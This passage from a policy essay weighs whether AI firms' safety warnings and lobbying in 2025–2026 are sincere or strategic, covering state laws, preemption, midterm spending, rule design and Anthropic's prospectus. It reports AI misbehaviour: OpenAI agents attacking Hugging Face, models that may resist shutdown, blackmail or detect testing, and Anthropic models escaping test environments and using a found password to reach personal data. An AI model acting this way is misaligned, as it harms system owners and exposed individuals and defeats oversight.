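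OpenAI endorsed two more California laws too late to make much difference. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must be independent and keep records. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September 2026, after the legislature had passed them, and Newsom signed them the same day. OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed that day, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane writes that OpenAI reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

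Neither law burdens OpenAI much at present. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that SB 813 does not itself require developers to hire an auditor, and auditors have until 2029 to register under AB 1405. Both laws could become important if a later statute required audits. For now, OpenAI's endorsements are consistent with any of the accounts.

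### Preemption as a strategy

In early 2025 the White House invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies from state laws, and Google also asked for federal law to override state laws. Anthropic's submission focused on government testing, security and export controls. In March, Axios (2025) observed that the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" and warning of dangers to talking about growth and beating China.

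The new tone suited a new administration that disliked regulation. If the warnings were meant to win protective rules, companies had good reason to stop once officials no longer wanted to make rules. But a company worried about being regulated at all would also have welcomed the change of subject. The shift is harder to explain if the warnings were sincere, because the models had not become less dangerous when the president changed.

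In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium, and Anthropic opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the measure from a budget bill. Support for the moratorium is the clearest case of attempted corrosive capture in the record, because the moratorium would have lifted state duties without replacing them with federal ones. It would also have freed start-ups from those duties, so it could not have protected the large firms from competition.

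The Trump administration has since tried to do something similar without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI transparency bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's.

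Congress has considered a bargain in which companies would accept some federal duties in return for relief from state ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the preemption.

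In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would set a federal floor, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules, and Democrats were about to take control of both houses.

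Support for this kind of bargain is the hardest position to interpret, because the same company could want it for two different reasons. If a federal law required regular audits and cancelled stricter state rules, an established developer might end up with fewer duties than the strictest states would have imposed, as the downplaying account predicts. A newcomer approaching the frontier might also have to pay for audits that most states would never have required, as the inflation account predicts.

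It could also sincerely want one consistent set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If he is right, preemption would lower a barrier to entry. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that a freeze would stop states from responding to new risks.

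Whether a company will accept a federal floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, reveals more about its motives than whether it supports preemption. A company that wants protection from competitors can accept stricter state laws because they burden its rivals too, while one that wants to escape oversight needs Congress to set a ceiling that no state can exceed. Anthropic has accepted a floor, since Amodei's November proposals would let states go further than Congress.

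OpenAI's position is less clear. In June it supported preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, but it did not say how strong that framework had to be. In September Lehane proposed "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards that Congress later adopts. He wrote that harmonising the rules did not mean freezing them. This suggests that he would treat federal law as a minimum standard, but he did not say whether stricter state laws should remain in force once Congress acts.

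### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of this argument spent money in the midterms, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework and light rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported both totals within days of the vote, so later filings may change them.

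Leading the Future's largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which together gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the couple later dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and that Brockman told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction". Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

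Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Meta ran its own operation aimed at state contests. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The amounts the committees spent may differ from what Meta announced.

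The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. By then OpenAI said it supported the RAISE Act, although its president had helped fund the campaign against Bores.

OpenAI replies that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity and that it isn't affiliated with Leading the Future. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* that Altman said in June he planned no political donations. In the same conversation, Altman defended industry donors, saying that if competitors used money to gang up on OpenAI, "we have to be able to fight back". The gift is good evidence of what Brockman wanted when he made it, but weaker evidence of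 OpenAI's policy. Charlie Blaettler, of the rival political group Guardrails Alliance, doesn't draw that distinction. He told Reuters that industry leaders say they support regulation without meaning it, because they know what the public thinks.

The election results are weak evidence of which side voters preferred. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. Sledge tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. It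 ran advertisements about subjects such as immigration, often without mentioning AI.

Leading the Future's spending fits corrosive capture, because the group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The spending does not fit the inflation account, because Andreessen is one of the main proponents of that account, although his firm also owns a stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic's gift fits the inflation account much better, since the company was paying to elect people who would regulate its industry. Public First helped to elect Wiener by giving $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But the laws Wiener and Bores wrote bind Anthropic too, and a company that believed its own warnings might have spent the money the same way. The gift fits the downplaying account least well,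 unless Anthropic expected the resulting laws to stay mild.

Federal lobbying disclosures are less informative than election spending because companies must report how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta reported more than $24 million across all of its business. OpenAI's increase shows that it cared more about federal policy, which either kind of capture would explain.

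### OpenAI's calls for limits in late 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before the end of the session. In his post, Lehane calls for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misalignment and show that their safeguards work. Stanciuc also lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the requests, but Lehane mentions such a test only as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, GPT-6 Astra.

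The attention to misalignment was new. OpenAI's June agenda on frontier safety focuses mainly on cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It suggests tracking AI's ability to improve itself and planning for the containment of models, but it never mentions misalignment by name. The Hugging Face break-in happened between the two documents. This sequence supports a modest version of the downplaying account, in which OpenAI asked for rules about misalignment only after its own misaligned agents had made the news. OpenAI may also have changed its position because it learned from the accident.

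Critics close to the White House accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, according to NDTV, but Lehane asked for nearly the opposite. He wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups and small developers. He also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. A company seeking protection from competitors might say the same to deflect criticism, so the thresholds in an actual bill, which determine who is covered, would be better evidence. Lehane named no bill, so his endorsement committed him to little, and by early December Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law.

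Altman and Brockman went further in their warnings on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

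OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much more intelligent than people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company was not describing alignment as a routine fault that engineers could fix, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was still playing down the danger from its own systems.

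The remedy fits the downplaying account better than the warning does. Altman and Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves, and they gave governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei, writing the same day, wanted a law. The OpenAI post also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

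OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If the laboratories adopted the measure as it stands, each would report its own distance from the limit.

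## Whether the proposed rules would shut out competitors

A company that exaggerated the danger to keep out competitors would need rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company. In an August 2026 post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to do the opposite, designing rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Enough of the rules' design is public to check much of this, starting with what they would cost and who would have to pay.

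### Compliance costs and the $500 million line

If we again assume that compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, exempting small firms changes who bears most of that cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

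The exemption spares the start-up and leaves the heaviest burden on the mid-sized challenger, which spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the leader does. A company that passed the exemption threshold by growing from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would spend all of the increase on compliance that year.

Few real prices for outside evaluation are available. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. At $200 million a year, the cost would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for the $50 billion firm and 40 per cent for the $500 million one. But no law required Anthropic to agree to that price, and a smaller developer with fewer models would presumably buy much less. METR, which tests models from several developers, announced $71 million in new funding over six months,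 according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). An assumed $20 million for one developer therefore isn't absurd, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

Revenue is also a poor basis for judging compliance costs when a company is still building its first product. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research would pay 2 per cent of that sum in compliance costs, and raising the rest would be much harder.

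The laws draw their lines in different places. They measure the computing power used in training by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Training compute | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Above 10^25 | None |
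| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly fall under all four. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws apply only to model developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

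In his August post, Amodei wrote that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold, which slightly overstates the exemption. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Only developers above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a full safety framework.

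Europe's compute threshold is the most likely to cover a newcomer, because a laboratory with one large model and no sales would exceed it. Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a financial one, so a low compute threshold would bring in rich companies' smaller models without affecting poorer companies. The complaint that Anthropic's sample bill sets its compute threshold too low overlooks this financial test. However, Hot Air was describing draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and the complaint would be justified if that draft dropped the financial test.

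Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. An exemption for companies below the threshold can therefore protect nearly every start-up and still burden the few most likely to threaten Anthropic.

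### Risk assessments and the power to block a model

Amodei's proposals grew stricter over six months. In June he moved from asking for disclosure to asking for an agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse a model's release. In his September essay, besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with China. He wanted companies to start coordinating voluntarily because legislation takes time. In his November essay he proposed five principles for legislation, which affect competitors in quite different ways.

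The first proposal would require developers to assess risks before training or internal use and to disclose serious incidents. A developer could keep sensitive material from the public as long as independent evaluators or regulators saw it. This would burden the leading companies least, because Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google already publish risk reports, while a company behind them might have to build the process from scratch.

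The rules would probably put competitors at only a small disadvantage, because a firm can write a thin report cheaply. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic itself has written one safety document for SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. A requirement that firms can meet with paperwork alone doesn't keep competitors out of the market, but it also does little to protect the public.

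The second principle has more force. It would make testing mandatory and let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. The leading company would face this power first, since its models reach dangerous capabilities first. Amodei also says Anthropic has urged the US government to test frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones, which would help challengers. But a long review would hurt a company with one product and impatient investors more than it would hurt Google.

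Open-weight developers would have the most trouble. Anthropic's framework calls for judging a model as its developer has deployed it, after taking "active safeguards into account". A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer can do none of this once it has released the weights, and no agency can recall the copies. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite verdicts because one has open weights.

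That difference in treatment may be justified. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a version that nobody can monitor is more dangerous. The difference would still be convenient for Anthropic, because American companies have come to rely on Chinese open-weight models that can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run, according to Hot Air. Limits on open release also take tools away from defenders. The American Conservative reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked such requests.

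Hot Air makes two complaints about China that are hard to reconcile. It says that the law would bind only American laboratories, and that its purpose is to drive foreign models out of the market. The law would give Chinese developers an advantage over Anthropic if it didn't cover them, but it could remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors if it did, perhaps by forbidding American companies to host untested models. Amodei's five principles don't specify whether the law would cover Chinese developers, so a bill would have to.

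### Embedded evaluators

The third principle would require every frontier company to host embedded evaluators from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. In September Amodei said these evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

The costs of desks, badges and laptops are trivial. The leading company has more to lose from a leak, because it has the most valuable secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds some details of model architecture from METR's embedded team because the evaluators may also work for other companies. An open-weight developer has usually published its architecture already, so it would give up less.

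The main difficulty for a company trying to catch up would be finding a qualified evaluator. Anthropic's framework would require developers to engage one within six months of a law's enactment, but Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of evaluators doesn't exist. If only a few organisations qualified, a smaller developer might have to wait while they served bigger companies. Government evaluators would reduce that risk, as would a rule that let a developer proceed with a model when no evaluator was available.

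### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

If an evaluator favoured Anthropic and judged its rivals harshly, the rules could shut out competitors even if their thresholds were set perfectly. Critics say METR is such an evaluator. Their evidence is mostly about people and money, and some of it is true.

Infobae reports that METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit, and became independent in 2023. It also reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include former Anthropic employees. These shared backgrounds might make METR sympathetic to AI companies in general, but they don't obviously make it favor Anthropic.

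METR responds to the charge about money by saying that it takes no funding from the AI companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It does accept large amounts of free model use from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. This access is valuable and a company could withdraw it, so METR still depends on the developers' goodwill.

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleges that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropies that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim but collected several relevant records. Moskovitz confirms that his foundation holds Anthropic shares and says he does not personally benefit from them. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which could have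 been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments together, so it does not show whether Anthropic is among them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation.

The final link, Coefficient Giving's funding of METR, is the least certain. The American Conservative writes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR. Infobae lists donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij and Packard foundations, and unspecified organisations tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. The list doesn't establish that Coefficient Giving is one of them. Grant records from both Coefficient Giving and METR would settle the question.

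Anthropic has personal ties to Open Philanthropy, which may have funded METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. These ties are a reason for METR to disclose its donors fully, but they don't show that anyone at Anthropic influences METR's findings. Hot Air's broader claim that Anthropic and its associates directly control the evaluators has no comparable support.

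The terms of METR's work at Anthropic are better evidence than its social circle. METR's six embedded researchers may publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and privileged legal advice, and METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Mowshowitz thinks that in practice even the embedded evaluators get less than the promised employee-like access.

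Anthropic still chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, and this is a more serious weakness than any of the alleged ties. The company's June framework proposes some remedies for a mandatory system, including a common industry fund to pay evaluators, waiting periods before they take industry jobs, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers. It would also bar an evaluator from having a financial interest in the developer. That rule might not cover shares owned by an evaluator's donor, so disclosure of funding should be compulsory. The framework lists it only as something a law "may" include.

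Accenture has the more ordinary conflict of interest. If the $1 billion contract was reported accurately, Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, which has an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

### The waiting period and the capability thresholds

Amodei's fourth principle would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

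The effect on competition depends on which companies have to wait. Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If the leader must wait 90 days before using its model for research, it can start on 1 April. An exempt rival can start the same day, so the leader loses its three-month advantage in AI-assisted research. If the rule binds both companies, the rival must wait until 30 June, and the leader keeps its advantage.

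Which of these would happen depends on what Amodei means by "significantly more capable." If he means more capable than the best model anywhere, the rival's April model is not an advance and would not have to wait. If he means more capable than the developer's own previous model, both companies would have to wait, and their ranking would tend to stay the same. A rival could still catch up by buying more chips or hiring better researchers, but not by putting a strong new model to work sooner. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule applies to new models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the first reading, under which the leader would lose its lead.

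Of these versions, a leading company that wanted protection would prefer the one that makes everyone wait, while a company in second place would prefer the one that makes only the leader wait. Critics disagree about which position Anthropic holds. Some call it a dominant incumbent, while others mock it for asking the government to stop Google. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker. If Google is ahead, a general freeze would help it most.

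The wait would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Their developer could refrain from using a new model in its own research, but it couldn't stop people who downloaded the model from using it in theirs. Regulators might respond by making the developer hold back the weights for 60 to 90 days. That delay would be serious for a model that briefly led the frontier, but modest for one that already trailed it.

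Under the fifth principle, the government could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each one. Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a candidate agency. He prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

The leader would again reach each threshold first and bear the cost of proving that its safeguards work, and followers could copy whatever it published. Amodei's version would restrict the companies with the weakest safeguards, rather than those with the most chips, as a compute cap would. Anthropic has built its business around safety research, so it could expect to pass sooner than a careless rival. That would give it an advantage, but a sincere advocate of safety would also want the law to favor cautious developers,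 since the public gains when they get ahead.

Who writes the thresholds matters more. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. If the agency copied Anthropic's internal procedures into the requirements, small developers would face a real barrier, because Anthropic would already comply while everyone else would have to reorganise. Requirements that specified results but let developers choose their methods would avoid much of this.

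### The antitrust waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors, which was the part of his plan that most resembled a cartel. A few days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for regulations and an antitrust exemption together were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal view and did not name Anthropic.

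Ferguson was right to worry about a truce among the leading firms combined with rules that keep newcomers out. The truce would probably collapse if smaller developers were free to catch up, and such rules would protect it. For similar reasons, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules.

Companies don't need a waiver just to discuss safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites similar opinions from Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Stanley Woodward, its current head, who offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A 2014 policy statement says that companies can usually share technical information about cyber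 threats without breaking the law.

The 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their justification, and Lawfare warns that an agreed pause might look like one of them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that the existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

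An antitrust waiver that covered only conversations would add little to existing law, while one broad enough to allow a joint slowdown would also allow the kind of agreement a cartel wants. Legislation can avoid this problem by imposing the same waiting period on everyone, so that competitors don't need to agree on anything. Amodei's five November principles take this approach and do not include a waiver.

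### Audits and liability

If Erickson is right that liability falls hardest on the biggest developers, a company that wanted rules to burden smaller rivals would prefer audits alone.

Anthropic's published position combines the two. Its June framework says that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption that it acted properly. Amodei also argued against immunity in November. The audits could help people sue, because evaluators would publish their disagreements with a company's account of its own risks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies exaggerate dangers to shut out competitors, because the largest developers would face most of that legal risk.

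Liability can also create barriers to entry, since a newcomer with no safety record might pay more for insurance or be unable to get it. A small company facing a billion-dollar judgment could go bankrupt, which leaves its victims unpaid and weakens its reason to be careful. Audits before release are more useful for small companies, even though they cost them proportionally more.

### Disclosure, licensing, approval and pacing

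Disclosure laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would do little to shut out competitors. They mostly require documents that the large developers already produce, and they exempt most companies that would struggle to write them. The company most likely to suffer is a challenger with annual revenue just over $500 million, which would lose a few per cent of that revenue at the assumed compliance cost. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises above $500 million would help such a company with little harm to the public.

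Licensing developers would do much more to protect incumbents, because a company without a licence could not compete. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting such a system, but Anthropic's framework would license evaluators, not developers. Altman's July proposal came closer to licensing developers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted an American-led international body that would certify companies as well as countries and use access to markets as leverage. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose voluntary reviews could later become a condition for selling a model. Incumbents would probably have more influence over a body they paid for than over an ordinary agency.

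Requiring approval before each model is released has some of the same effects as a licence. The leading companies would face the burden first, but it would fall most heavily on open-weight developers. How much it shut out competitors would depend on how long reviews took and whether evaluators were available. Open-weight developers have the strongest grounds for suspecting that the requirement is meant to protect the leading companies from competition. But they also have the fewest ways to make a dangerous model safe, so the requirement's design alone can't show whether a sponsor wanted to exclude them.

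Pacing would erase the leader's advantage, preserve the current ranking or favour the company with the best safeguards, depending on a few words in the statute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says any such policy should neither systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories nor invite misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Amodei's outline could meet both conditions if an independent agency set the thresholds and the waiting period applied relative to the best model available. A company trying to shut out competitors would probably oppose those two details when a bill was drafted.

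## What the firms tell investors, say in private and give up

If a chief executive warns of extinction only as a tactic, he should tell a different story when he needs investors' money or thinks nobody outside will hear, and he should be reluctant to give up much because of the danger. There is evidence on each point, because Anthropic had to describe the dangers of its technology to investors before it listed, some of the founders' old messages have become public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work in 2026 without being legally required to.

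### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells them shares. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponised it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that models might "resist shutdown", or even try blackmail to keep themselves running. In an earlier draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic also told investors that its models may notice when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

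Most of the press found this astonishing. Nolan's headline, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), narrowed Anthropic's "existential" to extinction. Reuters reported that few companies, if any, had suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. In the Los Angeles Times, Michael Hiltzik's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) called the prospectus extraordinary by almost any measure, but judged its mixture of conjecture and aspiration a fair example of the genre.

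Mowshowitz read the same pages and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his commentary on the prospectus, he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment problems as mostly prosaic. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

The wording mostly supports him. Anthropic attaches conditions to the danger, such as "if not developed and deployed responsibly". It also writes that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about catastrophe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. An investor can learn from this that some people are worried, but not whether the company thinks they are right. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September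 2025 Amodei publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He was talking about a broader set of disasters than extinction, but his statement is still far blunter than those in the prospectus.

Anthropic was much more specific about past incidents. It disclosed that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to get administrator access to someone else's system and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic blamed an error that left the test environment connected to the internet, and said it found no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

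### Why the length proves little

American securities law explains much of this pattern. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly listed shares can sue if the offering document misstates an important fact, or omits one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress has protected many forecasts by established public companies from such lawsuits if they carry proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

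Lawyers include every danger they can think of because an investor who loses money may sue over a missing warning, while hardly anyone sues a company for being too gloomy. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. The law also explains why Anthropic was so precise about the escapes, since some courts have found it misleading to warn that something "could" happen when it already has.

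The share of a filing devoted to risks is poor evidence of how frightened anyone at the company is. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of its filing's 277 pages to risks when it listed in June 2026. That is 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic. Yet SpaceX also has the risks of rocket launches to disclose, and Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. The two companies' lawyers may have different habits.

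Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have told their shareholders much less. Their annual reports for 2024 described AI mainly as a source of ordinary risks such as biased or inaccurate output, harmful content, lawsuits and new regulation. Microsoft acknowledged that some uses of AI "may have broad impacts on society", but none of the three warned of extinction. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Alphabet, had signed the 2023 statement that did. This difference between what the public heard and what shareholders read may only mean that Alphabet's lawyers didn't consider one executive's opinion a fact about the company, or that they thought it strange to warn shareholders about extinction. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, similarly argues that the law treats financial loss as the worst thing an investor can suffer.

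According to the same site, Anthropic faced a dilemma over how to describe the danger in its prospectus. Describing it as its own alarmed staff do would have given plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a signed admission. If the company had said too little, Evan Hubinger, who still runs its alignment research, would have been publicly contradicting the prospectus. Careful lawyers would probably have chosen wording between these extremes whether Amodei privately put the risk at 5 per cent or 50.

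The prospectus is a better test of the idea that companies use extinction as hype. Its frightening passages are in the section that lawyers write to prevent lawsuits. In their letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote only that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Anthropic thought the danger made its shares more attractive, it would be expected to emphasize the danger in that letter.

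Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. A company that expected regulation to protect it from rivals might not expect such responses to hurt it. But a list of risks wouldn't usually mention the benefits of regulation, so the warning is only slight evidence against the inflation account.

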